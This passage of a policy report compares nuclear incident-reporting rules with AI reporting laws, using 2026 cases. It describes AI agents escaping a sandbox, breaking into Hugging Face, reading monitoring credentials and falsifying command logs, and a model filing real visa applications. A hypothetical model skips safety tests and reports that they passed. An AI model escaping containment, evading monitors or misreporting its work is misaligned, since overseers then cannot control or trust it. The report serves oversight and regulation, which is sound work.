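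It is also unclear which rule, if any, required the filing. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if it harms nobody. But visitors could edit DseWiki, so the agents may not have breached its security. The Next Web notes that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm. OpenAI may have read the Code broadly, or it may have reported voluntarily, which the Commission's Guidelines encourage.

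No EU filing about the Hugging Face incident is publicly known. An OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but didn't name them. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Benifei doesn't speak for the AI Office, which may have heard earlier.

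The main argument against a duty to report is that the research model was never on the market, as Küsters points out. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology companies, stresses that Sol is a released product available in Europe and that its provider must report serious incidents. If Sol was already on the EU market in the second week of July, the exemption for testing before release would not clearly cover tests of it.

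OpenAI could say that Sol's 5 percent made no difference, because the research model would have broken in without it. That argument works for the intrusion as a whole, but less well for the part where, by OpenAI's account, Sol agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. A signatory of the Code would have to ask whether the copying was a serious breach in its own right.

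The Commission's inquiry covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, which found intrusions by its own models when it reviewed past test runs. On October 9, the independent experts who advise the Commission on general-purpose AI held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, according to the Commission. Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". The office requested information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, Constantin reported.

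The Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected organisations based in the EU. By early December it had replies from both companies but had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of December 4 that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies".

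Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission treats them that way, it could fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales without deciding whether the company should have filed an incident report, which would leave the gap in the reporting rules in place.

### What a reactor operator would have had to report

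Several of the NRC's triggers fairly closely match events in the Hugging Face case, and some would have applied before the attack. The sandbox was a barrier between the agents and the outside world, and in late May an OpenAI team saw that agents were getting through it. A reactor operator that finds a main safety barrier seriously degraded must telephone the NRC within hours. Under a similar rule, a regulator would have heard about the sandbox about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

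OpenAI had separate restrictions against communication between agents and against internet access, and the agents defeated both through the same internal service. This resembles a single cause that disables several trains at a reactor. Inside OpenAI's network, the agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. There is no report that they interfered with the tool, but the reactor rules also cover safety functions that could have failed, so the operator would have to consider whether the agents could have interfered with it.

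When OpenAI's staff began stopping evaluation runs on July 19, it was like scramming a reactor by hand. This would count as a valid actuation because they were responding to real conditions. The June alert is harder to compare to a nuclear event. The closest case, which is also reportable, is when plant conditions require emergency cooling water and none enters the reactor. But those conditions are written down in advance, whereas the on-call staff in June had to decide for themselves whether the alert was a reason to stop.

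OpenAI has since written such a rule. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This time limit is much like those in a reactor's technical specifications.

The duty to report plant behaviour that is not understood would have applied from early July, once the outage had led to a first report. The people handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand the communication between agents, although another team had seen some of it in May. An operator that must keep telling the NRC what it cannot explain has a reason to ask its own staff what they have noticed.

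The news-release trigger needs hardly any adaptation for AI, since in July OpenAI both announced the incident and contacted government authorities about it. An equivalent AI rule would have required OpenAI to notify its regulator directly, so the regulator would not have had to rely on a blog post to learn of the incident.

The wiki incident is most like a small radioactive release, because something that should have been contained got out and did no measurable damage. The NRC can compare a release with a published limit, but no such limit exists for AI agents' activity, and the number of edits doesn't measure how dangerous the edits were. The NRC's reason for wanting reports of harmless releases still applies, because agents posting thousands of messages on an outside website are evidence of a defect in how the developer contains them.

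### Where the analogy fails

OpenAI's sandbox had a clear purpose, and staff could recognise an agent's access to the internet as a failure without a numerical limit. But no regulator had approved the sandbox the way the NRC approves a plant's design, and OpenAI alone had decided that those agents should have no internet access. If OpenAI had allowed access, as developers do for many tasks, the same connection would not have been a failure.

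The same problem appears in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. It believes the version it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. A reactor operator that ran without required monitoring equipment for longer than its specifications allowed would have to file an LER. OpenAI had no such monitoring requirement at the time. It now requires monitoring when models at least as capable as Sol use tools in training or tests, but it wrote that rule itself and can change it.

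The seriousness of the event is also harder to judge. Engineers can calculate how much closer the loss of a cooling train brings a reactor to melting its fuel, but nobody has a comparable calculation linking an escaped agent to a catastrophe. A regulator could treat every escape as a serious loss of margin, but that would be a policy choice rather than the result of a safety analysis.

A repair also provides less assurance with AI agents than at a nuclear plant. When plant staff replace a faulty valve, they can test the new one and expect it to keep working. OpenAI finished rebuilding its internal service with tighter access controls on July 8, and agents found another way onto the internet that same day. A report that accurately described the original flaw and its repair would have left out the models' tendency to look for other routes.

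## What could trigger an AI report when no measured limit is exceeded

A trigger needs something to compare an event with. For a reactor, this is usually the design and the limits that the NRC approved. The AI laws mostly use harm instead, but harm comes late and tends to happen where the developer can't see it. A company may know that someone copied its model's weights but not what the thief did with them, while the thief's victims don't know about the theft. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this "detection asymmetry" and gives it as a reason to make reporting compulsory, because developers are usually the first to see a danger and have the least incentive to report it.

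They propose a short list of events that call for an immediate response even if nobody is hurt: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, outsiders obtain its weights, or the developer loses control of it. They took the idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. However, there is no agreed test for loss of control, as there is for smallpox.

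*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator imposed. Actions that compromise these limits can therefore qualify even if they cause no harm.

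The definition seems to fit a case that Anthropic disclosed the same month. A model under test had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, contrasts this with a cyberattack, where a computer system is the target rather than the source of the trouble.

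The agencies' practices are voluntary, and their definition would be loose for a legal duty. It includes "implicit" limits, which the operator may never have written down, and people will disagree about which actions are significant. A legislature that wanted a firmer rule could require reports based on more specific facts about a developer's work.

### A breach of the developer's own framework

One option is to require a report whenever a developer fails to follow its safety framework. Suppose a framework requires two security controls on any server that runs a model with strong hacking skills. A team runs such a model for three days with one control missing, and nothing goes wrong. A reactor operator that broke its technical specifications in a comparable way would have to file an LER. In California, a large developer would be breaking the law but would not have to report the violation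 as an incident.

The case is much harder if the developer's framework requires only "appropriate" controls, because the team can argue that one control was appropriate. The trigger also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since the developer with the most detailed commitments will have the most breaches to report. Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring frameworks to specify certain details, such as which controls apply at each capability level and how long a model may run without one. They could also exempt purely administrative breaches, as the NRC does.

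### An emergency stop

A scram is reportable even if everything worked. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is a decision to halt a model or a training run because of what the model is doing. It is easy to establish when a run stopped, but harder to establish why. Engineers also stop runs because of crashes, bad data and budgets, which would not interest a safety regulator.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks in the summer of 2026. According to The Next Web, the pause applied to the company's latest models intended for release. This case is difficult because the pause looks more like a management decision about risk than an engineer's response to a problem in one run. A rule could cover only stops made in response to a model's behaviour in a particular run, not general decisions to slow down.

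Staff might hesitate to stop a run if they then had to call a regulator. This objection is serious because the hesitation could do more damage than the report prevents. A short report that implied no fault would help. The rule could also cover runs that met the conditions for a stop but were not stopped, so that staff could not avoid a report by letting a run continue. A trigger that covered only actual stops would have missed the decision by OpenAI's on-call staff to continue after the June alert.

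### A safeguard that was off or did not work

Developers rely on filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that watch agents and sandboxes that contain them. A law could require a report when a developer discovers that one of these was off or ineffective while a model that depended on it was running.

Suppose that in tests before release, a developer's filter stopped 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons. A month after release, an employee finds that it stops only 60 percent of such requests in one language, and nobody knows whether anyone has exploited the weakness.

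No filter stops everything, and researchers keep finding new ways around filters. If every successful bypass counted as evidence of an ineffective safeguard, developers would file reports constantly. The rule could instead compare the filter's performance with the level the developer relied on when it decided to release the model. A drop from 99 to 60 percent would clearly count, but a drop to 97 percent might not, so someone would have to set a margin.

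Developers also switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The rule would need an exemption for this that applies only while something else contains the model. OpenAI was relying on the sandbox, so the first known escape from it in late May would have been reportable.

### A capability or behaviour outside the risk assessment

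California's definition of a critical safety incident has no clause for the discovery of a new capability. Yet the legislature's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, say that incident reports let the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public.

Requiring a report when a conclusion of the risk assessment no longer holds would fill this gap. Suppose a developer concludes that a model cannot find unknown flaws in well-protected software, and lets its staff use the model on that basis. Two months later, an engineer connects the model to better tools and the model finds several. The assessment was meant to establish that using the model was safe, and its conclusion no longer holds. The developer would therefore have to report the finding, though it might say that the model has no new capability because its weights have not changed.

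A rule that required developers to report every surprising discovery about a model would be far too broad, because such discoveries happen all the time and most are harmless. The NRC had the same problem with unanalyzed conditions and limited reporting to those that significantly degrade safety. An AI rule could similarly require a report only when a discovery overturns a conclusion that the developer relied on to train, use or release the model.

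Measurement would still be a problem. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even a model's cyber capabilities or its ability to help with weapons of mass destruction. Two developers could test the same model and disagree about whether it had passed a threshold. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August, OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached the company's own critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it paused some internal work on the model.

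### One flaw shared by many deployed models

A reactor's redundant safety trains are supposed to fail independently, but AI products often lack that independence. Thousands of companies may build on one model, and a single string of text might defeat the safeguards in all their products.

Gomez and colleagues propose assessing incidents together if they have the same root cause, as EU rules already require for computer failures at banks. They apply this to Grok, a chatbot whose users created non-consensual sexualised images at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might rate as moderate harm on a severity scale, but the combined harm was severe.

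Every copy of a model has the same weights, so all copies share any flaw. A trigger for shared flaws would therefore cover a chatbot's bad arithmetic as well as a failure of its safeguards. It makes more sense to limit the trigger to flaws that defeat a safeguard in more than one product or model, and to require one report for each flaw instead of one for each customer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether repeated failures of the same kind are one incident or many, and requiring one report per flaw partly answers that question.

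Some shared flaws affect more than one company. Matias and Zhang note that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. None of those companies could have known on its own that the problem was common, so the first report has to come from a trigger that doesn't depend on knowing this.

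### Missing logs and monitors that stop working

A developer could be required to report when a monitor stops running, or when the records of an agent's work are missing or unreliable. Without those records, the developer cannot tell what its agents did or whether a more serious trigger applied. Reactor operators must report a major loss of their ability to assess an emergency for a similar reason.

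The loss can be innocent, as when OpenAI wiped its agents' message board while rebuilding the internal service in July. When agents falsified the record of their commands, the log was complete but investigators could not fully trust it.

Small gaps in logs are common and usually have ordinary causes, and privacy rules may require a company to delete some records. The trigger therefore has to specify which records developers must keep and the longest gap allowed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that regulators specify what data developers must preserve. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. A gap caused by an agent should probably be reportable however short, because it suggests that the agent can interfere with the developer's oversight.

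This trigger is easier to check than most of the others, because a gap in a log has a start and an end, and an inspector can look for it without deciding why the model behaved as it did.

### Behaviour that the developer cannot explain

During a reportable event, a reactor operator must tell the NRC about plant behaviour that nobody understands. The same duty would be harder to define for AI because developers cannot fully explain most of what their models do. For example, if an agent does good work but starts leaving odd strings of characters in its working notes, engineers may disagree about whether the strings are messages to other agents or just noise, and have no way to settle the question.

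One solution is to copy the NRC's limit and apply the duty only after another trigger has led to a first report. A company that reported an outage would then have to mention the odd strings if it couldn't rule out a connection. This would have been useful during OpenAI's outage in July.

A broader rule could also require a report when no event is under way, if the developer's staff consider a behaviour important enough to investigate and still cannot explain it after a set time. The NRC already treats an operator's effort as evidence that the operator considered a matter significant. But a company could avoid the duty to report by not investigating, so the narrower rule seems the better place to start.

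### Developers write the reference themselves

A weakness of most of these triggers is that they compare an event with documents, tests or arrangements that the developer controls. The NRC reviews a reactor operator's safety analysis, but a frontier developer in California can revise its safety framework without anyone's approval. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions" and that safety would require verified compliance.

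Some triggers are easier to weaken than others:

| Trigger | Reference | How a developer could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the safety framework | The developer's published promises | Promise less, or in vaguer terms |
| Emergency stop | The fact that someone halted a run | Delay the stop, or give another reason for it |
| Safeguard off or ineffective | Performance in the developer's tests | Run easier tests, or claim to rely on fewer safeguards |
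| Capability outside the risk assessment | The assessment's conclusions | Write conclusions so broad that nothing contradicts them |
| Flaw shared by many models | The safeguards and products affected | Describe one flaw as several |
| Missing logs | The records that the developer must keep | Undertake to keep fewer records |
| Unexplained behaviour | What the developer's staff understand | Accept a weak explanation |

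One partial answer is to judge each event by the version of the company's framework in force when it happened. The company could still weaken the framework for later events, but it would have to do so in public and before it needed the change. Regulators could also prefer triggers that depend on recorded facts, such as whether an agent's traffic left a sandbox. That fact does not depend on how the company wrote its framework, although the company did decide that the sandbox should be sealed.

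A fuller answer is for someone other than the developer to approve the reference. California has recently passed two laws that could make this easier. According to the Governor, SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These assessors and auditors could check whether a developer's safety framework is specific enough that the developer could breach it, and whether the developer's tests support its conclusions. They could not calculate how close a model is to disaster, as engineers can for a reactor, because nobody yet knows how.

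The objection therefore applies most to triggers based on frameworks and risk assessments, and least to those based on escapes, stops and missing records. Self-written references are still useful, because a company's breach of its own promise is evidence that something went wrong, even if a better company would have promised more.

### Ten real events in ten million runs

Large developers use automated monitors to watch their agents, but making every alarm reportable would not work, because false alarms could far outnumber real events. Suppose, for illustration, that agents complete 10 million runs in a month and that an agent breaks through its limits in 10 of them. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the real events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless runs would raise 9 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

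- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alarms that are true: 9 ÷ (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09 percent, or about 1 in 1,100

If ten million runs include ten real events, a monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Catching the tenth event would add only one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about nine harmless runs, roughly 1,100 times fewer.

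If every alarm led to a report, the regulator would receive about 10,000 reports a month from this one developer, and one of the ten real events would still be missing. Reading the reports at ten minutes each would take about ten people working full time. Sidhu and colleagues expect that as AI systems grow, it will become harder to balance sensitive monitoring against the burden of frequent alerts.

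One remedy is to require reports only of confirmed events. The developer would investigate the alarms and report the nine real events. But the regulator would not learn of a real event if tired staff dismissed the alarm, and a company that never finished an investigation would never have to report anything.

The other remedy is to make some classes of alarm reportable. Some alarms are much more reliable because they record a simple fact, such as a connection from a sealed sandbox to an outside address. If that alarm went off 12 times a month and was right six times, a regulator could easily deal with all 12. The rule could treat an alarm in a listed class as a reportable event unless the developer shows that it was false. OpenAI's new internal rule for severe alerts has the same structure. Developers could report only totals for the remaining alarms, which would at least reveal a sudden rise.

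The two remedies work best together, because some events never set off an alarm. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. That figure may not apply to escapes by agents, since the incidents were faults in commercial services. But Hugging Face published its account of the July intrusion three days before OpenAI's own security alert, so a law that relied entirely on the developer's alarms would have applied only after that account was public.

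### Near misses and hazards

All these triggers could apply to near misses, but people use that term in different ways. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates AI incidents, which have led to harm, from AI hazards, which plausibly could. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts "near harm" events as incidents. So does *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which notes that this is consistent with safety science but does not suggest its definition is ready for use in law.

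As Hoefer explains, the October guidance defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. On May 26, an OpenAI agent first reached the internet. Under the OECD's definitions, this was at most a hazard, because it led to no harm. Under the agencies' definition, it was probably a full control incident, and a near miss would be an attempt to get out that the sandbox stopped. Regulators who ask for near misses therefore have to specify whether they mean events that nearly caused harm or events that nearly became control incidents.

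AI laws still mostly require reports only when harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that required near-miss reports as of April 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for duties to report serious incidents, as the OECD defines them, and found none in half of the jurisdictions. Researchers have started to treat coverage of near misses as a strength in a reporting system, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes it among its criteria for assessing countries' reporting arrangements.

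The usual argument for reporting near misses is that they outnumber accidents, so people can learn from them sooner. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and also cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. But a great many events "could have caused harm". Gomez and colleagues use a narrower test, which is whether the near miss revealed a weakness that also affects other systems or countries. In one of their cases, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 1.5 million authentication tokens, which programs use to prove their identity. The researchers did little harm, but someone else could have done a lot with the tokens, and the case met the near-miss test.

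Their criteria worked less well for an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The criteria excluded the case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology. That may be the right result, but the case suggests that a test for near misses can fail when investigators don't yet know what part a model played, which is when an early report would be most useful. The researchers chose and judged the ten cases themselves, so this sample can't show how often that would happen.

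Some harms are spread across many users and have no particular date, so they are neither near misses nor separate incidents. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers measure the normal level of such signs and report an abnormal rise, as banks do with losses from fraud. This would give AI something closer to a measured limit, but developers would first have to agree on what to count. Otherwise each company would again set its own baseline.

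### The case for narrow triggers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in an issue brief that reportable events need clear definitions based on evidence about harm. It accepts that less serious events and precursors can matter for safety, but does not think every anomaly, near miss or false positive should lead to a formal report. The false-alarm calculation and the NRC's experience with the unimportant calls of the early 1980s both support the industry's position on this point.

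A law could also impose a reporting duty too broad for anyone to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology cites the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, the incidents that companies must report under it still had no settled definition. An ambitious AI law could end up in the same position, leaving developers without a clear duty in the meantime.

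Another objection is cost. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that stricter monitoring rules would require more staff and technology and could become a regulatory "moat" around large companies. He was discussing OpenAI's proposals, and he also thought such protections might be necessary. The objection is weaker for a law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, since few small companies can afford a model of that size.

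These are good reasons for definite triggers, but a trigger can be definite without depending on harm. The theft of model weights and an agent's escape from a sealed sandbox are both narrow categories, and neither would produce thousands of reports unless something had gone badly wrong. Vaguer events, such as confirmed near misses, could go into the regular summaries that large developers already send Cal OES.

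### Proposals to widen SB 53

Earlier proposals tended to focus on models already available to the public. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), for example, proposed a mandatory system for incidents after public deployment. The incidents of 2026 drew attention to training and testing. On August 3 the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

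OpenAI made its own request on August 21, asking California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the company defined these as model actions that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, welcomed the request and wrote that policymakers still find it novel that a model can be dangerous before release.

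The wording covers only conduct that affects another organisation and puts confidential information at risk. If the same wording determined what developers had to report, they would have to report the Hugging Face intrusion but probably not the visa applications or the German wiki. They also would not have to report an agent that took over its own developer's computers.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. In the order, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend changes to state law, told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, and asked how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models.

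The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. They call for wider incident reporting and baseline standards set by the state. They would also require companies to have verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor's announcement does not define the new reportable incidents, but the other recommendations could supply triggers, such as a departure from a state standard or the use of a company's shutdown protocol. In the Carnegie report, published eight days earlier, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the early choices that will affect how California manages AI risk for years. Wider triggers would make that choice more pressing because there would be more reports to sort.

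According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, declared in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a disclosure process.

The table applies three definitions to events discussed so far. The answers for OpenAI's wording assume that this wording would determine what developers report, and those in the last column assume that the voluntary federal definition became mandatory.

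| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's wording | Federal "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Yes | Yes |
| An agent first reaches the internet from its sandbox | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Agents post thousands of messages on the German wiki | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| A model files real visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
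| A model skips safety tests and reports that they passed | Probably not | No | Probably, if the tests count as a control |
| An outsider steals a model's weights | Only if someone is killed or injured | No | No |

The federal definition would cover most of the events that California's law misses. It does not cover an outsider stealing model weights, because it concerns only what an agent does without instructions. If California adopted the definition, the state would still need a separate trigger for such theft.

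## When an event counts as discovered and how soon it must be reported

Even with a good trigger, a report will come late if the reporting period starts late. California allows developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will allow 72 hours. But on one reading of the laws, the California report would be due first because the two periods start at different times.

### The deadlines

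The reactor deadlines are in the eCFR's text of the telephone rule and the LER rule. The EU Code of Practice's deadlines are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and California's are in AGORA's copy of SB 53. IRMI, an insurance publisher, sets out New York's reporting rules, and Levi and colleagues summarise Illinois's.

| Rule | Event | Time allowed | Runs from |
|---|---|---|---|
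| NRC telephone rule | Declared emergency | 1 hour, and immediately after the call to state or local agencies | The operator's declaration |
| NRC telephone rule | Deliberate departure from the technical specifications in an emergency | 1 hour | Occurrence |
| NRC telephone rule | Start of a required shutdown, scram during a chain reaction, real need for emergency cooling water, news release | 4 hours | Occurrence |
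| NRC telephone rule | Serious degradation, unanalyzed condition, other valid actuation, safety function that could have failed, contaminated person sent to hospital, major loss of emergency capability | 8 hours | Occurrence |
| 10 CFR 50.9(b) | Other information with a significant safety implication | 2 working days | The operator identifies the information |
| NRC LER rule | Any event on the LER list | 60 days | Discovery |
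| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No fixed point |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
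| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A determination that it occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Apparently, discovery of the risk |

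Reactor operators have to report only events that occurred within three years of discovery. The deadline for a licensee event report (LER) was 30 days when *Event Reporting Guidelines* (Allison, Harper and colleagues, 1998) revised the NRC's guidance, and the agency extended it to 60 days in 2000. The four- and eight-hour deadlines for telephone reports may also change, since the NRC has proposed amending the rule for some non-emergency events.

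Davis Wright Tremaine lists incident reporting in Illinois among the duties that begin on January 1, 2028. That date is probably a year too late, because the reporting section takes effect with the act. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the governor's press release, cited by the news site MeriTalk.

### What starts the clock at a reactor

Most telephone deadlines run from the event itself, so an operator that takes three hours to work out what happened in a scram has one hour left to call. This is fair because control room staff nearly always know about a scram at once, from the alarms and the position of the control rods. The NRC allows some flexibility so that the call doesn't interfere with running the plant, but it does not want operators to routinely wait until the deadline is near.

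The deadline for reporting an emergency is different because it starts when the operator declares one, so an operator that hesitated to declare would delay the report. But if the reactor had also scrammed, the four-hour deadline for reporting the scram would still apply.

The deadline for reporting a hidden fault needs to run from a later point than the occurrence, because otherwise it would often expire before anyone knew of the fault. If an event is already over when staff find it, the NRC lets the operator count the time for both the telephone call and the LER from discovery. NUREG-1022 generally dates discovery from when someone sees the problem. If a technician notices something wrong and an engineer doesn't look at it until the following week, the 60 days run from the day the technician noticed.

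Some faults take more work to recognise. Suppose an engineer finds that a 20-year-old calculation for a pump used the wrong pipe diameter. Nobody can tell whether the pump still delivers enough water until someone redoes the calculation. The NRC accepts that the operator may need to evaluate such a fault before it knows whether to report, but the evaluation has to be faster for more important equipment. The operator should report once it has significant doubts that the equipment would work, even if it is not yet certain.

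When the NRC revised its guidance, commenters objected to making urgent telephone calls about events that were already over. They argued that the calls exist to help the agency respond to events in progress. The NRC disagreed and still requires calls about past events that fall within the three-year limit. The exception is a problem that could have made a safety function fail, which licensees must call about only if it still exists when they discover it.

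Under the three-year limit, an operator that takes long enough to find a past event could avoid having to report it. The limit helps the operator less with a design error, because an error that is still in the plant is a present condition, regardless of the design's age.

Some operators also believed that they need not report an event if an NRC inspector already knew about it or had found it. NUREG-1022 says the operator must still phone the NRC or file the LER. This matters for AI developers that talk informally to officials and may think that counts as reporting.

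### Discovery, awareness and reasonable belief

The AI deadlines all depend on what the developer knows, rather than on when the event happened. Their wording affects how much a developer can gain by investigating slowly.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident", but it does not define discovery. It could mean learning what happened, or concluding that what happened meets the legal definition. A developer could reasonably argue for the second reading, especially under the clause on deception, because it may not know for weeks whether a model's behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. But under that reading, each extra week of legal analysis delays the report by a week. The NRC's example of the technician supports the first reading.

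The requirement of harm further delays the start of the reporting period. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights in January, the security team notices the next day, and someone uses the copy to injure a person in June. There is no critical safety incident until June, and the developer discovers the incident only after learning of the injury and connecting it with the theft. The reporting period starts then, however quickly the security team noticed the theft.

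This also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only if a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the developer learned in March that the thief was about to use the copy in an attack, the rule would probably not apply, because nobody had been hurt yet. The rule works better when one person is already injured and more are in danger.

Under the EU's Code, the deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. This suits incidents that outsiders notice first, such as a failure in a hospital's computers that engineers later trace to an AI agent, because a developer cannot report a connection it doesn't know about. But the developer controls how quickly its staff look for the connection, so a slow investigation postpones the deadline.

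The Code limits this by covering links that a signatory only suspects "with reasonable likelihood". The wording is awkward, since the deadline still runs from when the signatory becomes "aware" of its model's involvement. The better reading is that a reasonable suspicion starts the period, because otherwise the reference to suspicion would have almost no effect on when a report was due. The Code also lets signatories miss the deadline in "exceptional circumstances". Developers outside the Code have only the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay", and one that investigated slowly would have to argue that the delay was justified.

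The Illinois act starts the 72-hour reporting period when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer cannot extend the period by delaying its conclusion that those facts legally amount to an incident, because a court can ask what a reasonable person would have believed given the same facts. But the developer can still delay the start of the period by putting off learning the facts.

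New York has the same test but adds an alternative deadline of 72 hours after a determination that an incident has occurred. The law does not specify which deadline applies if the two differ. A developer might claim the later one, but then the reasonable-belief wording would hardly ever matter, because the facts that support a reasonable belief nearly always come before the determination.

California and New York let developers amend a report when they learn more, so developers have less excuse to delay reporting until an investigation is complete.

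### One incident under every rule

Suppose a developer that has signed the EU's Code is testing a new model. An agent escapes the test environment and breaks into a hospital's computers, which delays treatment and injures a patient. Assume the incident is reportable under every AI law and, for comparison, that the NRC's deadlines apply to AI. The four events below each happen at 9 a.m. on a Monday in 2027.

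- **March 1:** the agent breaks into the hospital.
- **March 8:** the hospital warns the developer that someone on its network broke in and that a patient was hurt.
- **March 22:** engineers match the intrusion to the record of an agent's work.
- **April 5:** the developer's lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident.

The Code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach applies because it is shorter than the 15-day limit for harm to the patient. The table counts calendar days and gives the earliest and latest deadlines that someone could reasonably argue for.

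| Rule | Earliest deadline | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NRC call, 4 hours | March 1, 1 p.m. (from the intrusion) | March 8, 1 p.m. (from the warning) |
| EU Code, 5 days | March 13 (from the warning, if it creates a reasonable suspicion) | March 27 (from the link to the model) |
| California, 15 days | March 23 (from the warning) | April 20 (from the legal conclusion) |
| New York, 72 hours | March 25 (from the link) | April 8 (from the legal conclusion) |
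| Illinois, 72 hours | March 25 (from the link) | March 25 (from the link) |
| LER, 60 days | May 7 (from the warning) | May 7 (from the warning) |

California's deadline varies by four weeks, depending on what "discovering" means. If it means receiving the first warning, the California report is due two days before the reports to New York and Illinois. If it means reaching a legal conclusion, California may not receive a report until 50 days after the intrusion. A developer that waited for its lawyers' conclusion before reporting to anyone would by then have missed the Illinois deadline by 11 days and the Code's by nine.

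If on March 22 the engineers also found that the agent still had access to the hospital and could hurt another patient, the developer would have until 9 a.m. on March 23 to alert the police or another suitable authority.

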